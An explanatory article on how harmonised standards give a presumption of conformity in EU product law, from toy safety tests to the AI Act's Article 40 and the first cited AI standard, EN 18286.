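# Presumption of conformity through harmonised standards in EU product law

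## How EU product law uses technical standards

Presumption of conformity in European Union product law allows a manufacturer to show that a product meets the law by following a technical standard. Public authorities must then accept the product as compliant unless they can show otherwise. Only harmonised standards have this effect. Private standards bodies write them at the request of the European Commission (the EU's executive) to support a particular law. The effect begins with citation, when the standard's reference is published in the Official Journal of the EU. Following a cited standard is voluntary, and a manufacturer may prove compliance in another way.

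The EU has used this method since 1985 for goods such as toys, lifts and pressure vessels. The AI Act of 2024 extended it to artificial intelligence.

### From detailed directives to essential requirements

The 1957 treaty founding the European Economic Community prohibited import quotas between member states and measures of equivalent effect. It also let states restrict imports to protect health and safety, and each state had its own technical rules for doing so. A manufacturer of boilers or electrical goods might therefore have to redesign a product and pay for new tests for each country where it wanted to sell. Some of these rules mostly protected domestic producers rather than users, and it was often hard for outsiders to tell which ones did.

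In 1979, the European Court of Justice held in *Cassis de Dijon* that a product lawfully sold in one member state should in principle have access to the others. Germany had kept a French blackcurrant liqueur off its market because it contained less alcohol than German law required of fruit liqueurs. The ruling removed some trade barriers, but states could still block a product for good reasons, including safety. It therefore helped least with goods that could hurt someone, and the Community needed common rules for those.

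Common rules came slowly because the treaty required the member states' ministers to agree on them unanimously, and because legislators usually wrote the technical detail into the law itself. A 1978 directive, for instance, covered only the driver's seat on wheeled agricultural and forestry tractors. Such laws could take years to negotiate, by which time the technology might have advanced, and any change to a dimension or test method required further legislation.

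In May 1985 the Council, where national ministers meet, adopted a resolution on what it called a New Approach. Laws would now contain only essential requirements, which state the results a product must achieve rather than how it must be designed. The standards bodies would work out the technical detail. Their standards would stay voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product made to them met the essential requirements. A manufacturer that chose another design would have to prove that it met the requirements too. The Low Voltage Directive of 1973 had already relied on standards in this way for the safety of electrical equipment. In 1987 the Single European Act also made agreement easier by replacing unanimity with qualified majority voting for most single-market legislation.

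The division of labour is not clean, because under the New Approach standards committees usually make judgements about acceptable risk as well as engineering decisions. For example, how to measure the force needed to pull a part off a toy is an engineering question, but how much force the part should withstand depends partly on how much risk is acceptable.

### The New Legislative Framework

By the 2000s the EU had about two dozen New Approach directives, whose definitions and procedures did not always match. To make them more consistent, it adopted a package known as the New Legislative Framework in 2008. Ashton (2026) describes the package's two main instruments in *European product act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament. Decision 768/2008 contains model provisions for legislators to include in each product law, including procedures for assessing conformity and rules for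 the bodies that carry out those procedures. Regulation 765/2008 governs accreditation, the public system for checking that those bodies are competent. It also covered market surveillance until the EU moved that subject into a separate regulation in 2019.

The Decision is a template for legislators, so a manufacturer's duties come from the law for its product instead. These product laws follow the template to varying degrees. A separate law, Regulation 1025/2012, covers standardisation. It defines a harmonised standard and sets the rules for requesting and citing one.

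### One toy, from legal goal to CE marking

The Toy Safety Directive of 2009, which a newer regulation will replace in 2030, covers, for example, a soft rabbit with plastic eyes intended for children under three. One of its essential requirements is that toys for children under 36 months, and any parts that come off them, must be too large for a child to swallow or inhale. The directive does not specify a measurement or a test.

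The measurement and the test are in EN 71-1, the European standard on the mechanical and physical properties of toys. A tester twists the rabbit's eye, pulls it with a force of 90 newtons (roughly the weight of nine kilograms) and drops the toy several times onto a hard plate. If a piece comes off, the tester places it in a small metal cylinder 31.7 millimetres across, which approximates a young child's throat. If the piece fits entirely inside, it fails. Separate standards cover other hazards, including flammability (EN 71-2) and the release of elements such as lead from the toy's materials (EN 71-3). Each standard supports a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers.

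The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure that shows that the toy meets the law. If the manufacturer has applied cited harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements, it may carry out the assessment itself. If no such standards exist, or it has departed from them, it must submit a sample and the design documents to a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state, before the toy goes on sale.

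In either case the manufacturer compiles a technical file with its hazard analysis, drawings and test results, and keeps the file for ten years. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for the product. Then it puts the CE marking on the toy, its label or its packaging. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies with every EU law that requires the marking. No authority awards it, although shoppers often read it as an official seal of approval.

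From that point control passes to the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on the market and can order their correction or withdrawal. They check only a small share of what is sold. Ashton reports checks on 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, which the Commission itself considers insufficient. In the spring of 2025 customs and surveillance authorities examined toys and small electronic devices from four large online marketplaces and found 55% of them non-compliant. Laboratory tests put the share of dangerous products at 84%. The authorities had picked goods with a particular risk of non-compliance, so these figures are a poor guide to the average toy. They do show that a CE marking gives little assurance when the seller is careless or dishonest and nobody checks.

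### Four things people call a standard

Regulation 1025/2012 defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body has adopted for repeated use and that nobody has to follow. Much confusion about the EU system arises because people use the word "standard" for documents with different legal consequences.

| Kind of standard | How it comes about | Effect in EU product law |
|---|---|---|
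| International standard | A body such as ISO or IEC adopts it | No presumption of conformity |
| European standard | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI adopts it | No presumption of conformity, but national bodies must adopt it and withdraw conflicting national standards |
| Harmonised standard | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI adopts it after a Commission request, to support an EU law | No presumption of conformity until citation |
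| Cited harmonised standard | The Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal | Presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers |

The same text can be both an international standard and a European standard cited under EU law. ISO 12100, which covers risk assessment in machine design, began as an international standard. CEN adopted it as EN ISO 12100, and the Commission cited it under the Machinery Directive. Machine builders in Italy and Japan may therefore use the same text, although the citation matters only for machines sold in the EU.

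Many standards are never cited by the Commission, or are cited late. The first European standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, was published on 18 November 2026, as the European Commission announced in *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Publication makes the standard available to firms, but the standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. Many AI companies also advertise certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Customers may value the certificate, but it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

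### Who does what

The Commission proposes product laws to the European Parliament and the Council. Once a law is in place, the Commission asks the European standards bodies to write standards for it, through a decision called a standardisation request. When a standard is finished, the Commission decides whether to cite it.

Three recognised European standardisation organisations, all private bodies, write the standards. CENELEC handles electrical engineering, ETSI handles telecommunications and related technologies, and CEN covers most of the rest. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national organisations, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. They send experts to the European committees, vote on drafts and publish the finished text as a national standard, which is why a German toymaker buys a document called DIN EN 71-1. ETSI, by contrast, lets companies and research institutes join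 directly.

Notified bodies are often commercial testing and certification firms, and the manufacturer pays their fees. To limit this conflict of interest, the law requires them to be independent of the products they assess, and the member state that designated them must monitor them. Market surveillance authorities are public bodies. They can investigate a product they suspect is unsafe, even if the manufacturer has declared that it conforms and a notified body has certified it.

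### A framework under revision

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation that would repeal the existing one (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The proposal would mainly set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests, clarify the role of common specifications (technical rules the Commission adopts itself when suitable harmonised standards are missing), and allow interim results to support conformity before a full standard is ready (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The Commission expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four. Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the proposal. In early December small-business groups were pressing for stronger representation (Small Business Standards, *Joint position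 paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026).

According to Ashton, the Commission had also planned to revise the New Legislative Framework and the market surveillance rules in the third quarter of 2026. In September, *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (Euronews, 2026) described a draft law that would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a surveillance fee and centralise enforcement. The 2008 package and Regulation 1025/2012 continue to apply until Parliament and the Council adopt replacements.

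### Where the AI Act fits

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices and leaves most systems with light duties or none. The two parts that matter for standards are Chapter III, on high-risk AI systems, and Chapter V, on general-purpose AI models.

High-risk AI systems are the most strictly regulated class that the Act still permits. Some are high-risk because they are tied to a product already regulated by another EU law listed in Annex I. For example, an AI component that performs a safety function in a toy is high-risk if the toy must go to an outside assessor. Others are high-risk because they are used in a field listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring or law enforcement.

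Section 2 of Chapter III of the AI Act plays the same role as the essential requirements in the Toy Safety Directive. A high-risk AI system must have a risk management process, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for its users and effective human oversight, and it must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not specify what level is appropriate, just as the directive does not specify the size of a swallowable part. Section 3 sets out the obligations of the people and firms involved. Providers, the firms that develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name, must run a quality management system, ensure that the product undergoes conformity assessment, sign the declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking. Most of this resembles what EU law already requires for machinery and toys.

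The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has since postponed these high-risk rules. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

Chapter V looks much less like product law. It applies to general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which other firms can build into many products. All providers of these models must produce some documentation and have a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the legal category for the most capable models, roughly those the industry calls frontier models. Their providers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Models under Chapter V need no CE marking or certificate from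 a notified body, and the Commission supervises their providers directly through its AI Office.

Even so, Article 40 of the AI Act provides a presumption of conformity for both high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models, to the extent that a cited harmonised standard covers the duty in question. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC to write such standards for high-risk AI systems, and their joint committee, JTC 21, is doing so. The Commission had requested none for the duties of frontier model providers by October 2026.

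## How a standard comes to give a presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard takes about six years on average, from the Commission's first work on a request to the standard's citation. Articles 10 and 11 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) set the rules for the Commission's part, while the standards bodies' internal rules govern drafting and voting. The table lists the steps in order. Its averages come from the Commission's evaluation of the regulation, which officials presented to the member states in June 2025 (Council of the EU, *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation*, 2025). The times for the enquiry and the vote are the normal periods at CEN and CENELEC.

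| Step | Who decides | What can stop the standard | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardisation request | The Commission, after a vote by a committee of member states | A qualified majority against the request | 1.7 years |
| Acceptance | National standards bodies within CEN, CENELEC or ETSI | Refusal | 1 month |
| Drafting | The technical committee | Lack of consensus, or expiry of the request | 3.1 years, including the enquiry and vote |
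| Public enquiry | National standards bodies | A negative vote, or comments that force a redraft | About 12 weeks |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | A negative vote | About 8 weeks |
| Publication and submission | The standards body | Expiry of the request | 3 months |
| Assessment and citation | The Commission | A finding that the standard falls short of the request or the law | 11 months |

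Before the regulation took effect in 2013, the same route took an estimated 9.5 to 11.8 years, even without counting citation. Most of the saving came from the submission of adopted standards to the Commission, which used to take the standards bodies more than five years and now takes about three months. The Commission's own first step now takes 1.7 years, up from a year or less.

### The request and its acceptance

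The Commission normally announces in an annual work programme which standards it intends to request. It then drafts the request and consults the standards bodies and the EU-funded organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests. A committee of member state representatives votes on the draft before the Commission adopts it. The request sets a deadline and specifies what the standard must contain, and the Commission assesses the finished standard against the request.

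The AI Act request shows how detailed a standardisation request can be. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced a request from 2023. In it, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards must not contradict the Act's definitions. Where applicable, they must include test methods and criteria that an outsider can verify objectively. Each standard must also distinguish the clauses a firm needs to comply with the Act from those it does not, and list any relevant legal requirements it does not cover. CEN and CENELEC must report every three months. They missed the request's deadline of 31 August 2025, and the request expires on 28 February 2027.

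The standards bodies have one month to accept or refuse a request. Since a 2022 amendment, only representatives of the national standards bodies may make this decision and any later decisions to adopt, revise or withdraw the standard. This restriction matters most at ETSI, where companies are also members.

Most of the negotiation happens before the request is final. According to CEN-CENELEC's *From Policy to Practice* (2026), training material for the officers of their technical committees, a temporary group comments on the Commission's draft and flags any content, deadline or lack of resources that could make the work unfeasible. The group must raise these problems early because CEN and CENELEC cannot accept a request conditionally, for example on the understanding that the Commission will later fund the work or extend a deadline.

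After the European standardisation organisations accept a request, they can merge or split the requested standards if they justify it, but adding a standard or extending a deadline requires a new request. Once a request expires, they have no legal basis for offering standards under it. A committee that runs late could therefore finish a technically sound standard that the Commission cannot cite until it issues another request.

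### Drafting, enquiry and vote

Experts nominated by the national standards bodies write the text in working groups and try to reach consensus. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that they use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility. The experts also label each clause as normative or informative. A user must follow the normative clauses to claim compliance with the standard.

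The committee also writes Annex ZA (Annex ZZ in CENELEC standards), a table that matches each essential requirement with the clauses that cover it. A standard may cover only some of a law's requirements, but the annex must show its coverage accurately, and CEN-CENELEC instruct committees to cite specific subclauses rather than whole sections. A manufacturer can then see for which requirements it must still prove compliance in another way. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a vague annex weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely, because nobody can tell exactly what the standard covers.

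Standards often include requirements that have no counterpart in the law, such as those on compatibility between products. Meeting these requirements gives no presumption of conformity, and ETSI's *OJEU citation EC checklist* bars a standard from implying that it does.

Outside consultants working for the Commission, known as HAS (harmonised standards assessment) consultants, check the drafts of most harmonised standards as they are developed. CEN and CENELEC blame these checks, together with the Commission's quality reviews and citation procedure, for much of the system's slowness. CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity* compares drafting times for harmonised standards with those for ordinary European standards, which need no such checks. In 2024, a harmonised standard written from scratch in Europe took 3.1 years to draft, against 2.6 years for an ordinary one. Standards based on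 international work took 4.4 years if they were harmonised and 2.7 years if they were not.

The checks probably explain part of the difference, but the comparison cannot show how much. A committee writing a harmonised standard also has to translate a law into technical terms, and its members have more reason to argue over the wording because the standard will have legal effect. The larger gap for international standards fits this explanation too, since they were not originally written for EU law.

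When the draft is ready, the national standards bodies put it out to public enquiry. Anyone with an interest can comment through these bodies, which also vote on the draft. If they approve it and it needs no technical changes, the committee can send it straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises the text and the national bodies hold a second vote, which CEN and CENELEC call the formal vote. Commission officials may attend committee meetings as observers, but they cannot vote at any stage.

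CEN or CENELEC then ratifies the standard, and the national members publish it. CEN and CENELEC also offer it to the Commission for citation. Until 2025 they offered standards in quarterly batches, which accounts for much of the three-month average in the table. They now offer each standard as soon as it is published.

### What the Commission checks

Under Article 10, the Commission and the standards bodies together assess whether a finished standard complies with the request. The Commission also decides whether the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover and, if so, must publish its reference "without delay". Publication took 11 months on average in 2024, although CEN-CENELEC put the average for 2026 at about eight months.

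The Commission described how it will assess AI standards in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, had complained about a lack of transparency in the drafting of the standards. In November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

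The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it would base its final review on a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which they originally drew up for the HAS consultants. One group of criteria concerns coherence with EU law. A standard's requirements must fit the legislation, and its text should avoid interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably.

The Commission had applied a similar test when it considered whether the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 could cover the AI Act's quality management duty. It found the standard unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall objective differed fundamentally from the Act's. In the Act, risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO management standards define risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty, which can include a threat to the organisation's own business.

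The standard must also be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A clause that required a provider to test its system "sufficiently" would presumably be too vague, since one provider could run ten tests and another ten thousand, and both could claim to have followed it.

Tests must be appropriate and reproducible, so that a firm can demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. This is relatively easy for a toy, because two laboratories that pull on the same toy's eye with 90 newtons should get the same result. It is harder for AI because, as Bisconti and Galisai point out, a model can produce different outputs from the same input, and fixing its settings for a test may not reproduce the conditions in which people use it. They suggest counting a test as reproducible if the measured property stays stable under controlled variation. For example, a standard could require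 a laboratory to measure an error rate over many runs and report how much it varied, without requiring identical outputs.

The last criterion is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the manufacturer's competence or resources. A machinery standard can specify the force a guard must withstand, but it should not require the manufacturer to employ an engineer with ten years' experience.

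This criterion fits the AI Act awkwardly, because Article 17 places a duty on the organisation by requiring providers to run a quality management system. The Commission asked for a standard to support that duty. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the standard, EN 18286, was cited on 14 October 2026. The Commission evidently does not apply the criterion literally where the law regulates how a firm is run.

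In its reply, the European Commission also said that its role is limited to making sure that the standards bodies follow EU procedure and that the content of the standards aligns with the essential requirements. If both conditions hold, it has no power to interfere with the technical substance. In practice this boundary is hard to maintain, because officials cannot decide whether a test satisfies a legal requirement without some view of how demanding the test should be.

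### Why the AI Office reviews AI standards itself

The Commission can call on HAS consultants when it lacks the expertise to assess a standard. For the AI Act, it chose to rely on its own staff. Two units of the AI Office have technical knowledge of AI and experience with standardisation, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, supports them.

In February 2025 the Commission tried this out on all the draft harmonised standards for the AI Act. About a dozen officials reviewed them against the checklist. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission concluded that it had the expertise for the final review. This was a self-assessment, but the exercise does show that officials could find serious problems while the committee still had time to fix them.

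Using in-house reviewers also lets the Commission catch problems earlier. At the time of the reply, seven Commission officials had observer seats in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They explain the law to the experts and can object to a weak clause well before the committee submits the standard, though they do not draft the standards themselves. According to the Commission, when it relied on outside consultants, quality problems often surfaced only when a standard came up for citation, which led to rejections or further revision.

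The arrangement reduces the officials' independence. Officials who have spent years advising a committee may find it harder to reject its work than a consultant would, especially if the committee followed their advice. They may also face pressure to approve a standard that the Commission needs for its own law to work smoothly.

### Citation, restriction or refusal

If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts an implementing decision adding the standard to the list of references in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity begins on the day of publication. If the Commission refuses, firms may still follow the standard as good practice, but doing so does not give them the presumption. The committee can revise the text and resubmit it while the request is in force. For AI standards, the Commission has said that a refusal would lead it to reconsider writing common specifications, which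 it was not planning to do when it replied.

The Commission can also publish the reference to a standard with a notice that restricts the presumption. The notice may exclude certain clauses from the presumption, or withdraw it from products that use the standard in a certain way. The text of the standard does not change, so a manufacturer must read it alongside the notice in the Official Journal, since a product can comply with every clause and still lack the presumption.

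### The EN 18031 cybersecurity standards

EN 18031 is a recent example of restricted citation. The Radio Equipment Directive covers wireless products, and three of its essential requirements concern cybersecurity. Equipment must not harm networks, must protect personal data and privacy, and must protect users against fraud. According to the European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024*, these requirements apply to the products concerned from 1 August 2025.

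The Commission requested standards for the three requirements in 2022, and CEN and CENELEC wrote one part of EN 18031 for each. Part 1 covers network protection for internet-connected radio equipment. Part 2 covers equipment that processes personal data, including connected toys, baby monitors and wearable devices. Part 3 addresses fraud in internet-connected equipment that handles money or virtual currency.

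In the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025), dated 28 January 2025, the Commission cited all three parts with restrictions.

| Part | Clauses | Restriction | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | All sections headed "rationale" or "guidance" | These sections give no presumption | They contain explanations and examples, not specifications |
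| 1, 2 and 3 | 6.2.5.1 and 6.2.5.2, on default passwords | No presumption if the user can choose not to set and use a password | This option leaves authentication risks unaddressed |
| 2 | 6.1.3 to 6.1.6, on access control in toys and childcare equipment | No presumption if the manufacturer applies the subclauses numbered .4.2 within these clauses in a way that does not ensure parental or guardian control | Some of the permitted kinds of access control may be incompatible with parental control |
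| 3 | 6.3.2.4, on assessing secure updates | The assessment criteria in this clause give no presumption | None of the listed methods is sufficient on its own to protect financial assets |

The restrictions remove the presumption from the "rationale" and "guidance" sections and clause 6.3.2.4, whatever the manufacturer does. For the password and parental control clauses, they remove it only for certain designs, but the effect on those designs is wider. If a camera lets its owner skip the password, Part 1 gives no presumption for the network protection requirement, even if the camera follows every other clause.

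A firm that makes a baby monitor can rely on the presumption for privacy and declare conformity itself if the monitor forces parents to set a password and gives them control over access, and the firm has applied the rest of Part 2. If parents can skip the password, the firm needs a certificate from a notified body, as the Chinese research institute CAICT explains in *The European Commission has incorporated EN 18031 into the harmonized standard*. The maker of a payment device cannot similarly design around the restriction on clause 6.3.2.4, so it will usually need a notified body to assess how the device protects its updates.

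The Commission objected to the substance of the standard. It judged that an optional password was too weak and that a digital signature alone did not make updates secure enough for financial assets. Both are judgements about acceptable risk, and the national standards bodies had already approved different ones. By restricting the citation, the Commission could overrule them on these points without making the committee redo the whole standard. Manufacturers received a mostly usable standard six months before the requirements applied. If the Commission had refused to cite it, many would have needed a notified body.

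### Formal objections

Under Article 11, a member state or the European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard that it believes does not fully satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. The objector must give the Commission a detailed explanation. The Commission then consults the committee for the law concerned, or other experts if there is none, and decides. The Commission imposed the restrictions on EN 18031 on its own initiative during its assessment, without needing such an objection.

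Member states have more control over the outcome of an objection if it comes after citation. Before citation, the Commission decides whether to publish the reference, publish it with a restriction or leave it out. It must consult a committee of member states but need not follow the committee's advice. After citation, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the reference, but a qualified majority of the member states can block its decision. Firms may already have designed products around a cited standard, which is some reason to make the citation harder to change.

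While the Commission considers an objection to a standard, the standard's reference stays in the Official Journal and the presumption continues. Withdrawing the reference does not in itself make products that follow the standard illegal, but their manufacturers then have to show conformity in another way, which for some products means going to a notified body. The Commission informs the standards body of its decision, can request a revision, and publishes information about the outcome through its *Notification system*.

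Companies, researchers and campaign groups cannot lodge a formal objection. If they find a flaw in a cited standard, they have to persuade a national government or the Parliament to object, or ask the standards body to revise the text. The Commission's 2025 evaluation found the objection procedure lengthy, complex and inefficient, according to the summary in the Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025). If a dangerous product is already on sale, a market surveillance authority can rebut the presumption for that product with its own evidence, without waiting for the objection procedure. The standard keeps its legal effect for other products.

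## What a firm gains by following a cited standard

If a high-risk AI system conforms to all or part of a cited harmonised standard, authorities must presume that it meets the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III of the AI Act, to the extent that the standard covers them. Article 40(1) sets out this presumption of conformity, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables* reproduces it in full.

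### The conditions in Article 40(1)

The presumption of conformity applies only if the Commission has cited the edition that the firm uses. Each citation names a dated edition, such as EN 18286:2026, so a firm that built its procedures from an earlier draft has to check them against the published text. Any restriction the Commission attaches to the citation, as it did for EN 18031, narrows the presumption.

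The system must also conform to the standard, which means the firm has followed the mandatory clauses in practice. Buying the document or naming it in a declaration is not enough. The words "or parts thereof" in Article 40(1) let a firm follow only some clauses and claim the presumption for the requirements those clauses cover. But clauses often depend on one another, so a partial claim may cover less than the firm expects.

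Even a firm that follows every clause of a standard is presumed to meet only the legal requirements listed in the standard's Annex ZA. These may include how a provider organises its testing but not how accurate the system must be.

### The burden of proof

Suppose an authority asks a provider whether its testing procedures are adequate. Without a cited standard, the provider has to defend the procedures themselves, including its choice and timing of tests. If the authority finds the explanation weak, it can conclude that the provider has not shown compliance. If a cited standard covers testing procedures, the provider only has to show that it followed the relevant clauses. The authority must then accept that the procedures satisfy the AI Act unless it can show that they do not. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, describes this as a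 shift in the burden of proof and adds that it is not automatic approval.

The provider still has to prove that it followed the standard, so it needs records. The European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), the template for EU product laws, requires a manufacturer's authorised representative to provide all the documents needed to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. Article 21 of the AI Act places a similar duty on providers.

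If an authority finds that the presumption never arose, for example because the provider skipped a mandatory clause or made up its test records, it can treat the provider like any other firm that has to prove compliance without a standard. If the provider did follow every clause, the authority can still rebut the presumption by showing that the legal requirement is not met. This is harder, because the authority needs evidence of its own, such as test results, incident reports or an expert's analysis. Neither Article 40 nor Regulation 1025/2012 specifies how strong that evidence must be, so the threshold will probably depend on national procedural law.

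A successful rebuttal of the presumption of conformity often means that the standard has a gap. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, when a national authority reports non-compliance to the Commission and the other member states, it must state whether shortcomings in harmonised standards are a cause. If the Commission agrees that they are, it must start the formal objection procedure.

The presumption is easier to rebut for a physical product than for a firm's internal procedures. An authority that doubts a toy's safety can buy one and test whether its eyes pull off. To challenge a provider's procedures, it has to show that they are inadequate even though they follow a standard the Commission has accepted, and the Act describes adequate procedures only in general terms. A presumption based on a management standard may therefore be hard to rebut. It is also worth less, because a firm with good procedures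 can still make a bad product.

### What authorities and courts can still do

The presumption of conformity arises when a provider follows a cited standard, whether or not anyone has inspected the system. A provider may pay a certification firm to audit it against the standard and show the certificate to customers or authorities. The certificate is evidence that the provider followed the standard, but a private certificate does not create a presumption of its own.

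The presumption does not stop a market surveillance authority from investigating. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, the authority can require action even against a system that complies with the Act, if the system still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). Following a cited standard in good faith should count in the provider's favour when an authority sets the fine, since Article 99 requires authorities to consider negligence and the measures the firm took.

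Private claims fall under other laws. For example, a rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination would normally sue the employer under equality law. Once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. The employer could use the provider's test records as evidence, but it could not rely on the presumption of conformity in Article 40(1) of the AI Act to defeat the claim.

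### EN 18286, the first cited AI Act standard

EN 18286:2026 sets out how a provider should run its quality management system, the written procedures a firm uses to control its work. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. The citation came about three months after adoption, much sooner than usual. The Commission announced it on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, but the standard's legal effect dates from the citation's publication on 14 October.

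CEN's *EN 18286* (2026) is meant mainly for providers of high-risk AI systems in any sector, according to its scope statement. It supports the quality management duty in Article 17 of the AI Act. Many firms already have a quality management system based on ISO 9001, the general international standard, but its definition of quality includes meeting customers' expectations, whereas CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for public enquiry, defines quality as meeting legal requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. An employer might be satisfied with a tool that quickly rejects most applicants, but the tool would not meet the definition of quality in EN 18286 if it discriminated.

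The draft covers a system from design to retirement. A provider must identify the laws that apply, turn them into requirements it can check, and set acceptance criteria for its tests. It must validate that the system is suitable for its intended purpose before putting it on the market. It must also assess its suppliers, control later changes and monitor the system in use. Senior managers must set the quality policy and provide the resources.

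The published standard, EN 18286, gives providers a recognised way to organise their compliance work, but it leaves most of the requirements for the AI system itself to other standards, which JTC 21 is still preparing. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* therefore exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything".

### An invented recruitment firm

A hypothetical Danish firm with 60 employees makes software that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and employers use the ranking to decide whom to interview. The software includes a language model that the firm licenses from another company. Recruitment software is high-risk under Annex III, and the firm must comply from 2 December 2027, the date set in the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

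Following EN 18286 gives the firm a recognised set of procedures to check itself against, and a stronger position if an authority later questions them. It does not save the firm the cost of an outside assessment, because the firm would assess its own conformity with or without a standard. Among the Annex III systems, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, may need a notified body.

The table shows which duties Annex ZA covered in the October 2025 draft, with an example of what the firm might do for each. JTC 21 could revise the annex after the enquiry, so a provider has to use the version in the published standard.

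| Duty in the AI Act | Clauses in the draft | Example at the recruitment firm |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11(1), first sentence: prepare technical documentation before sale and keep it current | 8.7.1 | Updates the file whenever it changes the ranking model |
| Article 17(1), opening sentence: have a documented quality management system | 4.1 to 4.4, 5.1, 5.3.1 to 5.3.3 | Writes down which products and offices the system covers |
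| Article 17(1)(a): compliance strategy | 4.4, 9.3.1 to 9.3.3 | Decides how it will judge whether an update needs a new conformity assessment |
| Article 17(1)(b) to (d): design, development and testing | 8.3.1, 8.3.2, 8.4 | Sets the acceptable error rate before it runs the tests |
| Article 17(1)(e): technical specifications | 4.4 | Records which standards it follows and how it fills the gaps |
| Article 17(1)(f): data management | 8.5 | Records where its CVs come from and how staff label them |
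| Article 17(1)(g): risk management | 8.1, if the risk management system complies with Article 9 | Reviews known risks before each release |
| Article 17(1)(h) and (i): monitoring after sale and incident reporting | 9.4, 9.5 | Collects complaints from employers and applicants |
| Article 17(1)(j) to (m): communication, records, resources and accountability | 4.5, 5.3.1 to 5.3.3, 7.1, 7.3, 8.7, 9.2 | Checks the company that supplies its language model |
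| Article 17(2): proportionality and rigour | Not covered | Justifies any simplification itself |
| Article 72: post-market monitoring | 9.4 | Checks whether rankings change as employers use the tool for new jobs |

Under Article 17(2), a quality management system should be proportionate to the provider's organisation, but every provider must keep the rigour and level of protection needed for its systems to comply. A firm of this size might therefore give one employee several roles that a large company would divide among departments. EN 18286 allows such adjustments, but if an authority thinks the firm has simplified too much, the firm cannot use the standard to prove that its system is still rigorous enough.

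The draft table has no rows for Article 17(3) and (4), neither of which applies to the recruitment firm. Article 17(3) lets providers that already need a quality management system under another EU law, such as medical device makers, build the AI procedures into it. Article 17(4) lets financial institutions meet most of Article 17 through their existing internal governance rules.

### What the firm must still prove

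EN 18286 covers the procedures for managing data, but not whether the data are good enough. A firm might record that it trained its model on ten years of CVs, who labelled them and when it will delete them. If nearly all the successful applicants in those CVs were men, the firm could follow clause 8.5 fully and still breach Article 10, which requires training data to be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The standard also requires the firm to set acceptance criteria for its tests, but the firm has to show that the error rate it chose satisfies Article 15.

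The draft's entry for risk management gives a presumption for Article 17(1)(g) only if the firm also uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9. EN 18286 does not cover Article 9, so the firm has to prove compliance with that article separately before relying on this part of the presumption. It also has to show that it meets the requirements on logging, information for employers, human oversight and cybersecurity.

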